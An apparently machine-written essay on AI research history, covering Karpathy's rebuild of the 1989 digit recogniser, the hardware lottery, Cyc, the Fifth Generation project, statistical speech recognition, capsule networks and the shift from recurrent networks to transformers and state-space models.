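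In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt this network to see how much 33 years of research would have improved it. His laptop trained it in 90 seconds, compared with three days on the original workstation. The original images seem to be lost, so he took digits from the later benchmark, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels and drew the same numbers for training and testing. His copy made 82 errors on the 2,007 test images, somewhat fewer than the original's 102. He then added newer methods one after another:

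| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (the rebuilt network) | 23 | 82 |
| A different measure of error at the output | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

The last version took almost four times as long to train and would have taken nearly twelve days on the 1989 workstation. The largest improvement came from shifting the images, which any programmer could have done in 1989.

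Karpathy also tried the old methods with more data. Training on 50,000 images, about seven times as many, cut the error rate from 4.09% to 2.74%. Adding the new methods cut it to 1.25%. Someone who could label a thousand digits an hour would have needed about a week to label the extra 43,000, so money could have bought more handwriting data. Photographs and text became plentiful only with the Web, so they fit Popular Science's description of data as the missing ingredient of 1989 better than handwriting does.

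These results are good evidence that more research effort would have produced better networks on the same computers. But they make the research look easier than it would have been. Karpathy already knew which changes were worth making, and he judged each one by its score on the test images, which slightly overstates the improvement. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find the same changes among many that failed. A hundred week-long trials would have taken one workstation two years, or twenty workstations five weeks. Twenty basic RS/6000s would have cost about $260,000 at 1990 prices, less than 1% of DARPA's neural network programme.

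Some of the most important inventions also show no benefit on a problem this small. Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer, which applies the design behind today's chatbots to images, and could not get it to match the 1989 design. Several other modern methods help only in much larger networks. Karpathy concluded that if sent back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. Nobody could have inferred from a drop from 82 errors to 32 that the same methods would one day tell dog breeds apart.

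### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that neural networks were held back for decades because they did not suit the available hardware and software. In the section "The Lost Decades", she points out that most of what deep networks needed, including backpropagation and shared weights, was in place by 1989. She blames the long gap before their success largely on "incompatible hardware".

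An ordinary processor carries out a few instructions at a time and fetches numbers from memory through a narrow channel. Many programs reuse the same few numbers, so the channel hardly matters. But a neural network has to use all its weights for every image, so a processor running a large network spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. GPUs are much better suited to this work. Hooker gives the example of a group that in 2013 needed only four GPUs and two processor cores for the cat-recognition task that had taken Google 16,000 cores a year earlier.

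Software mattered too. LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, were designed for logic and were awkward to use for neural networks. Most neural network researchers programmed in lower-level languages such as C++, and good shared tools began to appear only in the 2000s.

LeCun's group trained networks with several layers on ordinary processors in the 1990s, so Hooker overstates her case when she writes that this "simply wasn't possible". Elsewhere she is more careful, admitting that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware because there are so few cases to learn from. Her main current example, capsule networks, has not yet succeeded on any hardware, so it cannot settle the question.

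If hardware was the obstacle, funders might have paid for specialized machines. Several groups built neural network chips in the late 1980s and 1990s, but each chip needed its own software and expensive custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to fund the next version. The maker of the Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer from 1985, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out.

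The usual objection to special machines is that ordinary computers overtake them. By Hooker's figures, processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so their speed doubled roughly every three years. A special chip four times as fast as an ordinary one would lose its lead in six years, and developing it would take two or three of those years. It would also commit its owners to one kind of network, whereas they could reprogram an ordinary computer to run new kinds.

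Liu is more optimistic about special-purpose machines. The Stanford Research Institute stored its weights in magnetic cores, and Liu calculates that 10,000 such weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, would have matched 100 million operations a second, nearly three times the peak speed of a 7600. But engineers would have had to design circuits for backpropagation and rebuild them whenever an experiment needed a different network. Tesauro's work depended on changing the size of the network and the settings between runs.

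GPUs are the main exception to the objection. They were special-purpose chips, but ordinary processors never caught up with them on this kind of arithmetic, because video game players kept paying for faster GPUs. Research agencies could hardly have replaced those customers. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million to develop, while DARPA's entire neural network programme around 1990 had $33 million. Funders would probably have done better to buy ordinary computers and hire people to use them.

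### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even a well-run programme on ordinary computers might have missed the best ideas, because some methods show their advantage only in large networks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied this in language models. An earlier estimate suggested that better methods had cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed recent improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a factor of less than ten.

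Most of the missing progress seems to come from replacing LSTMs, networks with loops that read text in sequence, with transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the experiment. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, and extrapolating to those of 2023 gives a factor in the hundreds.

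This happens when two methods have scaling curves of different steepness. Suppose that, as computing power C grows, the avoidable part of the old method's error shrinks in proportion to C^(−p) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−q), where q is larger than p. If the methods are equally good at a budget C₀, then the saving from using the new one in place of the old one at a larger budget C is a factor of

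(C / C₀)^(1 − p/q)

With p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, the exponent is 0.2. A laboratory with a budget of C₀ would see no difference between the methods. With a thousand times more computing, the new method saves a factor of 4, and with a billion times more, it saves a factor of 63. Below C₀ the new method does worse, so a laboratory that can run only small experiments would reject it.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Improvements that also worked with small amounts of computing reduced the computing needed by up to a factor of 3.5, but the most important improvements depended on large amounts. If neural networks in general behaved like this, funders in 1975 could have paid for many small experiments without seeing anything remarkable.

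The comparison between LSTMs and transformers could not have been run then. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted start at 10¹⁶ operations, which would have taken a 7600 almost nine years at its peak speed and an RS/6000 more than forty. But their networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million weights, and the difference in slope was already visible. A group that trains networks of several sizes and plots the results can find a promising slope before it can afford a large network. Tesauro noticed something like this in backgammon with 40 hidden units.

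Both studies are about recent language models, so they are only indirect evidence about the 1970s or 1990s. The factors for 2017 and 2023 come from extending the measured curves far beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that researchers have put much less effort into finding good settings for large LSTMs than for transformers, so part of the gap may come from poor settings. This difference in effort may itself result from neglect, since fewer people work on tuning a method that few people use.

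### How many years

The shortage changed from period to period, and so did what money could have done about it:

| Period | Main shortage | What more money could have bought |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1971 | A way to train hidden layers | Time for mathematicians to look for one |
| 1972–1985 | People who knew of backpropagation and wanted to use it | Salaries and supercomputer time |
| 1986–1998 | Computing power, labelled data and better training methods | Workstations, labelled digits and many more trials |
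| 1999–2012 | Computing power and labelled photographs | Large groups of computers and people to label pictures |

More support would have made the most difference in the second period, when the method and fast enough computers both existed. A small group with a few hundred thousand dollars a year could have trained networks to recognise digits or play simple games by about 1980.

The breakthrough of 2012 would have been much harder to bring forward. A hundred computers of the 1990s, costing $1.3 million at the 1990 price of a basic RS/6000, could at best have cut AlexNet's training from more than twenty years to about three months. In practice it would have taken longer, because the computers would have had to keep exchanging their results. Memory was another obstacle, since AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, 30 times the memory of NCAR's Cray. By about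 2005 faster processors and cheaper memory would probably have made such a project manageable, and the Web held enough pictures, although somebody would have had to pay people to label them.

As of December 2026, a reasonable estimate is that steady support from the early 1970s could have brought the first useful multilayer networks forward by five to ten years, and the 2012 breakthrough by two to seven. If the breakthrough required GPUs, it could have come only about two years earlier, because GPUs became easy to program only in 2007. Bringing it forward by seven years would have required a funder to spend millions on computers and labelled photographs around 2003, when the best evidence for neural networks was that they could read handwritten digits about as well as a support vector machine.

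## Cyc, the Fifth Generation project and rule-based speech recognition

If neglect can hide an approach's potential, generous support should reveal it, and three projects in symbolic AI allow a test of this. Cyc, an American attempt to write down common sense, has run for four decades. Japan's Fifth Generation project built special computers for logical reasoning, and in the 1970s ARPA paid for speech recognisers that relied largely on hand-written rules. In all three, people could read the programs' knowledge, so the results also matter to anyone hoping to build AI systems that people can check.

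### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because his earlier programs kept reaching a point where they produced no new ideas. The Automated Mathematician, his 1976 thesis project, began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for combining them. It arrived at the concept of prime numbers but then produced trivial arithmetic. Lenat concluded that a program can learn only things close to the knowledge it already has, so people would first have to give it a huge amount of everyday knowledge.

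Cyc stores this knowledge as statements in a formal language. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, use Andorra as a simple example of deduction. In a simplified version of Cyc's notation it would look like this:

- Fact: (isa Andorra Country)
- Rule: (implies (isa ?X Country) (hasBorders ?X))

The rule means that if anything, here called ?X, is a country, then it has borders. Suppose a user asks whether Andorra has borders:

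1. The program searches for the statement (hasBorders Andorra), but nobody has entered it.
2. It looks for a rule with a conclusion of that form and finds the one above, with Andorra in place of ?X.
3. The question is now whether Andorra is a country.
4. That fact is in the database, so the answer is yes.

The user can then inspect the fact and the rule behind the answer. Most of Cyc's statements hold only by default. Cyc can infer that Pingu flies because Pingu is a bird, and withdraw that conclusion when someone adds that Pingu is a penguin. Each statement also belongs to a context, so "Socrates is alive" can be true in 450 BC and false today.

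Harder questions take many steps, and the search grows quickly with each step. If ten rules fit at every step, a six-step proof is one of a million possible chains. Cyc's language makes this worse because it can express statements about other statements, such as who believes what. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a general reasoning program for such a rich language runs much too slowly. Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc in the mid-1990s, therefore wrote more than 1,000 specialised reasoning programs, each fast on a narrow kind of problem. By 2007 its engineers had noticed that Cyc ran faster with its most general reasoning program switched off, and in 2010 they stopped using that program.

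### The price of common sense

Lenat first planned to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles, which he thought would take about 150 person-years. His team soon realised that Cyc needed the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. It was hard to anticipate what to include. An early version of Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue, because somebody had entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

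Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by itself once it knew enough to read. The forecast kept moving:

| Year | Facts and rules | What Lenat expected or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 1 million | Cyc will be ready to learn by reading in 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, re-entered in a new language | It will start to learn by itself within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | It will have 100 million by 2007, as many as a typical person |
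| 2015 | 15 million | The preparation is 95% complete |

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) announced that Cyc was ready for commercial use. By 2017, Cyc had 24.5 million rules and 1.5 million terms, according to IEEE Spectrum, but was still nowhere near general intelligence.

Using talks, reports and archived web pages, Yuxi Liu estimated that Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million statements (quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc*, 2025). That is just under $7 a statement, and roughly 50 people working for 40 years. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh gives much larger figures of 400 researchers and over $500 million. A team of 400 would have reached 2,000 person-years in five years, so Haigh's figures seem to describe the whole industrial consortium where Cyc began.

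A good rule took much longer to produce than the average statement. Lenat's team estimated about 80 minutes per rule, including the interviews beforehand and the testing afterwards. At that rate, 30 million rules would have taken some 22,000 person-years, eleven times the actual total. Most of Cyc's statements must therefore be simpler facts, or ones that people entered with a lot of help from software.

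### Why Cyc never learned to read

Translating English into Cyc's language turned out to require much of the common sense that Cyc was supposed to get from reading. "The ink is in the pen" and "The sheep is in the pen" have the same grammar, so a translator has to know the sizes of things to tell which kind of pen is meant. In a 2006 test, about half of Cyc's automatic translations were correct. In 2023, people were still checking every new statement by hand.

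Cyc found customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, about half of the company's revenue came from US government agencies, and most of the rest came from firms that wanted to search several databases with a single query. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors used Cyc to find groups of heart patients for research. Staff added about 120,000 statements to Cyc for this project, but Lenat reported that 95% of the statements it used in its answers had been there before the project. This figure is the best published evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful. However, some former employees suspected that simpler software written for each customer would have done most of the same work.

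Liu concludes that Cyc has failed, a verdict Tsai also quotes. Cyc's defenders give reasons to question this. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Others blame secrecy for Cyc's small influence. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, write that restricted access prevented an open community from forming around Cyc, and that the free version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of the whole. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc may have had a lukewarm reception because it was closed. A former employee, writing on Hacker News as catpolice, recalled that Lenat was "weirdly unimpressed" by open source and that paid work took priority over attempts to revive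 OpenCyc.

Secrecy explains why outsiders made little use of Cyc, but Cycorp's own staff had the whole system for decades and could not get it to learn by reading. Haigh suggests that a single consistent knowledge base may have been impossible to build. This was probably not the main obstacle, because Cyc allows statements in different contexts to contradict each other. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, more plausibly concludes that representing the world usefully takes more than logic.

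Cyc may also have been too small. It never reached the 100 million statements that Lenat thought a typical person knew, and at $7 each, the missing 70 million would have cost another $490 million. Researchers could have tested this by giving Cyc the same questions with one, ten and thirty million statements and plotting the results, but no such curve is public. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus that nobody had published any systematic evaluation of Cyc. They pointed out that even proof that it was useless would help, since other researchers could then stop worrying about repeating its work.

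Meanwhile, other methods took over many of the jobs Lenat had in mind for Cyc. In 1995 he wrote that experience would show how far people could get with something simpler. Chaudhri and colleagues, who want a new, open successor to Cyc, concede that information retrieval, grammar correction, translation and speech understanding have all made great progress since then, largely through neural networks and simpler databases of facts.

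### Japan builds computers for logic

Cyc ran on ordinary computers for most of its life, so one could argue that it lacked the right hardware. The Fifth Generation project is a better test of that idea. It ran from 1982 to 1992 under Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that it cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. That is over $400,000 per engineer per year, so much of the money presumably went into machines. The yearly budget was about three times that of DARPA's neural network programme around 1990.

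A special institute, ICOT, did the research with staff on loan from Japanese electronics companies. Its own statement of the *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing. ICOT chose to write its software in logic programming languages, in which a program is mostly a list of facts and rules:

- parent(Hana, Ken)
- parent(Ken, Yui)
- grandparent(X, Z) if parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z)

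When asked for Yui's grandparent, the computer finds that Ken is Yui's parent and Hana is Ken's parent, and answers "Hana". The programmer does not specify the order of the search. With thousands of families, different processors can search different ones at the same time. ICOT hoped that this would make logic programs run very fast on parallel machines.

The engineers delivered the machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, describes the resulting system as the world's fastest and largest computer for this kind of work. ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains that the ten-year project had three stages and that its government funding was to depend on what the researchers had achieved.

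Almost nothing commercial came of the Fifth Generation project. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that it was meant as basic research for the benefit of all countries, never to make Japanese industry more competitive. This is a fair answer to complaints about sales, but if the research had uncovered great potential in logic programming, people elsewhere would have had good reason to build on it. ICOT released its software free of charge in 1992, and about 2,100 people downloaded it over the next two years or so. Dozens of universities used one of its languages for teaching, which is respectable for a research tool but small for a national project.

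The project's last phase, which ended in 1995, moved its software to ordinary Unix computers. IEEE Spectrum blames the collapse of the American expert systems market in the late 1980s partly on the fact that those systems also needed special hardware, which could not compete with cheap desktop machines. ICOT was right that parallel computers would become important for AI. But the parallel chips that succeeded were GPUs, which are poorly suited to logic programs because these programs branch unpredictably as they search.

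### Speech recognition without a grammar

Speech recognition allows a closer comparison, because some groups used hand-written rules while others used statistics in the same years. ARPA's programme of the 1970s mostly used hand-written rules. Frederick Jelinek, who took over IBM's speech group in 1972, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM entered the field because it feared that computers would soon be fast enough for every customer, and it expected speech recognition to need a lot of computing power.

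IBM's managers assumed that the group would need linguists and lent it three. One of them, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar" of English. He never did, and the phrase became a standing joke. Jelinek came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and treated a spoken sentence as a message garbled on its way to the listener. If A is the recorded sound, the program looks for the sequence of words W that gives the highest value of

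P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, which the group estimated from recordings. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, which the group estimated by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text.

Suppose a speaker says "sue the lessor". "Lessor" and "lesser" sound alike, so the first factor doesn't distinguish them. If "sue the" occurs 200 times in the text and "lessor" follows it 10 times, the estimated probability of "lessor" is 0.05. "Lesser" never follows "sue the" in the text, but if the program gave it a probability of zero, it could never recognise the phrase "sue the lesser partner". With a vocabulary of 5,000 words there are 125 billion possible three-word sequences, and even 100 million words of text contain fewer than one in a thousand of them.

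Jelinek's group therefore mixed the three-word frequency with the frequencies for pairs and for single words:

P = λ₃ f₃ + λ₂ f₂ + λ₁ f₁

Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "lesser" makes up 0.1% of the words that follow "the" and 0.01% of all words. Its probability is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00031. For "lessor", the first term alone is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, about a hundred times as much. The program therefore writes "lessor", although nobody has given it a rule about leases or grammar.

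There was little digital text in the 1970s. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which it had transcribed while defending against antitrust cases. By 1984 the group had a system with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Users had to pause between words, and the system needed separate training for each speaker. Jelinek remembers it running in nearly real time, while Haigh reports that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. They may be describing different versions.

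IBM attended ARPA's meetings but did not compete, so nobody tested its system directly against the rule-based ones. Within ARPA's programme, Jelinek considers Dragon, a statistical system by two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, clearly better than Harpy, the best of its rivals, but he was not a neutral judge. He also argues that ARPA's task was easier than IBM's. ARPA's sentences, all questions and commands about ships, had a perplexity of about 2, which means that predicting the next word was about as hard as choosing between two equally likely words. IBM's first artificial test language had a perplexity of 7. A ten-word sentence therefore had about 1,000 possibilities in ARPA's task and about 280 million in IBM's.

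The judgment of other researchers is better evidence. Bob Moore, who had trained in formal grammars, says in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure the approach could not be useful. Haigh writes that by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in most research on language processing. By the end of the decade, an ordinary home computer could take dictation in continuous speech. Richard Sutton, whose learning rule Tesauro used for backgammon, later cited speech recognition as one example of general methods overtaking human expertise as computers improve.

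Jelinek's approach was unfashionable, but IBM, one of the world's richest computer companies, paid for it and supplied the machines. IT History Society's *Frederick Jelinek* quotes the linguist Mark Liberman recalling that IBM was working on general dictation when most other American groups had chosen very limited problems or stayed out of the field. Good funding therefore revealed the potential of Jelinek's approach, which it did not do for Cyc or the Fifth Generation project.

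### Readable models that people did not write

Jelinek joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist, but his group kept looking for ways to use grammar. In 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the structure of a large number of English sentences. Most of the annotators were local housewives rather than linguists, because Jelinek wanted quantity and expected their errors to cancel out. The system still relied on human knowledge of English, but in the form of examples from which a program could extract its own rules. This was much cheaper than asking experts to state the rules and foresee every exception.

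Rules that come from data can still be readable. Anyone can look up how often "lessor" follows "sue the" in IBM's counts, although nobody could read through all of them. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which he developed in the 1980s, are a better example. Experts draw a diagram of what influences what, and the program attaches probabilities to the links. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. On a wet day, the probability that it has rained is

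0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

A person can check every number in this calculation, and a program can estimate them from weather records. According to Haigh, leading researchers from both the symbolic and neural network camps took up probabilistic methods within a few years of Pearl's work. Pearl received the 2011 Turing Award for that work.

Hand-written rules also remain useful where people have already written the rules down. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of income tax, where the law specifies the calculation and the taxpayer needs an exact answer with reasons. Cyc had no such text for facts such as that a melted statue is no longer a statue, because nobody had needed to write them down.

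Cyc and the Fifth Generation project are strong evidence that money and dedicated hardware are not enough to turn hand-written logic into general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence against interpretable models that learn from data, because neither project focused on building one.

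## Capsule networks and recurrent networks

The Fifth Generation project built computers to suit its programs, but most researchers have to use the chips on sale. Since about 2012 those have mainly been GPUs, which were poorly suited to two kinds of neural network. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton's group first got working in 2017, have mostly been limited to small images. Recurrent networks, which contain loops, led language processing until 2017. Transformers then replaced them, but recurrent networks returned a few years later in a new form.

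### How capsules vote

A convolutional network is a network with shared weights, like LeCun's zip code reader. Most of these networks pass on only the strongest response in each small patch of the picture and discard its exact position. They can therefore detect two eyes and a nose without checking that these are arranged like a face, and they need many examples to handle a new viewing angle.

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton proposed grouping a neural network's units into capsules. Each capsule outputs a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's direction represents properties such as the position, size and angle of the object the capsule detects, and its length, always below 1, represents the probability that the object is present. In Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest Research and the Future of AI* (2021), Hinton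 gives the example of a network that finds a possible eye and a possible nose and uses each to predict where the face should be. If the predictions agree, there is probably a face.

A circle might also be the wheel of a car, so its capsule has to vote for several larger objects, and most of those votes are wrong. Routing by agreement sorts them out:

1. The network multiplies each lower capsule's output by a learned table of weights, one for each higher capsule, to get its vote u.
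2. Each lower capsule starts by dividing its influence equally among the higher ones.
3. Each higher capsule adds up its votes, weighted by these shares, to get a total s. It then shortens the total to an output v, whose length is ‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²).
4. The network multiplies each vote by the output it contributed to, u·v, and adds the result to a running score b. A lower capsule's new shares are proportional to eᵇ.

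Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually for three rounds. Suppose the network has found a circle and a triangle, and the higher capsules are a face and a car. Both parts vote (2, 0) for the face. For the car, the circle votes (0, 2) and the triangle (0, −2). With equal shares of 0.5, the face's total is (2, 0), and its length shrinks from 2 to 4/5 = 0.8. The car's votes cancel out. The face's score is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the car's is 0, so each part now gives the face a share of e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 1) = 0.83. The length of the face's output rises to 0.92 in the second round and 0.94 in the third, while the car's stays at 0.

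### Early results and a problem with the software

Sabour and colleagues compared capsule networks with ordinary convolutional ones on handwritten digits:

| Test | Error, capsule network | Error, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard digits | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Two digits printed over each other | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Digits turned and stretched in ways neither network had trained on | 21% | 34% |

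On the standard digits, the capsule network had 8.2 million adjustable values, and the network it was compared with had 35.4 million. Routing made little difference on these digits. The error was 0.29% with one round, in which the shares are still equal, and 0.25% with three. On overlapping digits, where two objects can occupy the same pixels, the extra rounds reduced the error from 7.5% to 5.2%.

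Capsule networks did worse on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where seven of them together got 10.6% wrong, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the varied backgrounds, since a capsule network tends to account for everything in the picture. They compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition at the start of the century, as an approach that was better in principle but still needed "a lot more small insights".

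Two years later, Paul Barham and Michael Isard described trying to run capsules on the usual chips in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). Colyer (2019), in a summary under the same title, reports that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. Much of the trouble was in the software. Engineers tune a small set of standard operations by hand for each chip. A programmer who needs any other operation can use a tool that generates the code automatically, but in one test on an ordinary convolution the generated code was still eight times slower after an hour's search. The alternative is to build the new operation out of the standard ones. This was the easiest and fastest option for capsules, but it meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

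Barham and Isard called this inflexibility "a real brake on innovative research". Hooker uses their experience as present-day evidence for the hardware lottery. But Barham and Isard measured how slowly capsules ran, which doesn't show whether capsules can be accurate.

### Tests of the routing itself

One way to separate the two questions is to switch the routing off while keeping the network and the chip the same. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) did this in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, comparing each of five routing methods with fixed equal shares and with random ones. On CIFAR-10, the original method classified 88.4% of images correctly with three rounds of routing and 86.5% with ten. The same network got 90.9% with equal shares and 91.1% with random ones. Only one of the five methods beat both alternatives, by a margin well within the variation between runs.

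Routing did not help with rotation either, the kind of change capsules were meant to handle. The team trained networks on digits turned by up to 30 degrees and tested them on digits at any angle. The original method scored 59% with routing and 62% without it.

This test was somewhat unfair to the original design. Paik and colleagues put a single capsule layer on top of a deep convolutional network. For the original method, they first averaged the features over the whole picture, which removes most of the information about where the parts are. But two of the other four methods kept that information and also gained little or nothing from routing.

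Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 designs and examined their inner workings to see whether the networks broke pictures down into parts and wholes. In a network with five capsule layers, the routes through the middle layers hardly changed from one picture to the next, so they could not represent how a particular picture was put together. In the fourth layer, 63% of the capsules were also permanently inactive, and in other experiments the figure reached 84%.

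They traced the inactive capsules to the learning rule. The correction to a capsule's outgoing weights is proportional to its output, and the correction to its output is proportional to those weights. If both become very small, neither can recover. Networks without routing scored higher because their equal shares keep more capsules in use.

Capsule networks also require a lot of arithmetic on any chip. A layer that connects 1,000 capsules to 1,000 others, each with an output of 16 numbers, needs a separate 16 × 16 table of weights for every pair, or 256 million weights in all. Attention, the mechanism in transformers that does a comparable job, uses a few 16 × 16 tables for all positions. By Mitterreiter and colleagues' formulas, routing also takes about 16 times as much computation as attention at this size.

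So the original routing method was at fault, and faster chips would not have fixed it. It failed in networks small enough to train on ordinary GPUs, and the versions without routing had no better hardware. However, Mitterreiter and colleagues mostly tested the 2017 design, and a different kind of capsule might avoid these problems. Hardware may have slowed the search for one, because slow experiments leave time for fewer attempts.

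Later capsule networks have improved, mainly by simplifying the routing or dropping the repeated rounds. In *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024) tested capsule networks on photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories. The older routing methods needed too much memory to train on pictures of that size. An earlier method without repeated rounds classified 45% correctly, while theirs reached 73%, or 82% after pre-training on pictures with missing patches. On all 1,000 categories, the best capsule result Mitterreiter and colleagues could find was 60%, compared with about 91% for the best transformer.

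Others have tried to make capsule networks faster. *FastCaps* (2025) adapts the routing to chips whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, partly by replacing a slow exponential function with five multiplications and five additions. In *MSPCaps* (2025), Hu, Han and colleagues cut the number of capsules in the first layer from 1,152 to 84. But they still tested their networks on digits, small pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10, and their largest network had 10.9 million adjustable values, less than a fifth as many as AlexNet.

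Hinton himself moved away from the original method. He told the interviewer that routing was "complicated to make it work", and that his group had put a transformer inside its newer capsules. The parts now exchange information before they vote, so a circle with a nose-like triangle in the right place is already likely to be an eye when it votes, and it no longer votes for a car.

### Why transformers displaced recurrent networks

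A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary called its state. In the simplest version, with a single number for the state, the update is

hₜ = f(w hₜ₋₁ + u xₜ)

where xₜ is the current word in numerical form, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word, w and u are weights and f is an S-shaped curve. To calculate the state after the thousandth word, the computer first needs the state after the 999th, and so on back to the beginning. Backpropagation has to go through the same steps in reverse. During training the whole text is available from the start, but most of a GPU's arithmetic units have nothing to do while they wait for the previous step. Training on many texts side by side helps only until the memory is full, as *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, points out.

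A transformer uses attention instead of a running state. For each word, attention compares that word with the others in the text and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. The comparisons don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do huge numbers of them at once. The drawback, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is that the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 words takes up to a million comparisons, and one of 100,000 words takes up to ten billion.

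Transformers succeeded partly because they suited GPUs better and partly because attention can directly look up words from much earlier in a text, which recurrent networks tended to lose track of. Gundlach's comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the main recurrent design, measured computation in arithmetic operations rather than hours, so how well each design ran on GPUs cannot explain why the LSTMs did worse.

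### A recurrence that trains in parallel

The curve f is what forces the computer to go step by step. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) explains that if each update only adds something to the state, the additions can happen in any order. Suppose the rule is

hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

and the inputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The states are 2, 5, 8.5 and 12.25. The last one is also

8 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.125 × 2 = 12.25

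which uses only the inputs and a list of weights (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) that the program knows in advance. It can therefore calculate every state at the same time. The curves don't disappear from the network. They move to the connections between layers, where they no longer hold up the reading of the text.

State-space models are recurrent networks of this kind whose state is a long list of numbers. S4, published in 2021, was one of the first successful ones. According to *M3TR* (2024), the computation needed to train S4 on a text of length L grows roughly in proportion to L log L, much more slowly than the L² growth of attention.

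S4 had a weakness in language. The factor of 0.5 in the example applies to every word, so the model cannot decide to remember a name and forget a filler word. *Vision Mamba* (2024) describes how its successor, Mamba, lets the settings depend on the current input. In simplified form, the rule becomes

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

with a different aₜ at each step. A value near 1 keeps the old state and a value near 0 erases it. The fixed list of weights no longer works, but the program can combine neighbouring steps instead. Let the four inputs be 2, 4, 6 and 8 again, starting from a state of 0, with factors of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5:

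- Steps 1 and 2 together produce a state of 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5.
- Steps 3 and 4 together multiply whatever state they receive by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and add 0.5 × 6 + 8 = 11.
- Joining the two gives 0.5 × 5 + 11 = 13.5, the same as going step by step.

The first two calculations don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. This method is called a parallel scan. According to figures in *SSM-RDU* (2025), one version handles 1,024 steps in ten rounds but does about ten times as much arithmetic in total. *Mamba* (2023) uses a version that needs less arithmetic and cites a 1990 description of it.

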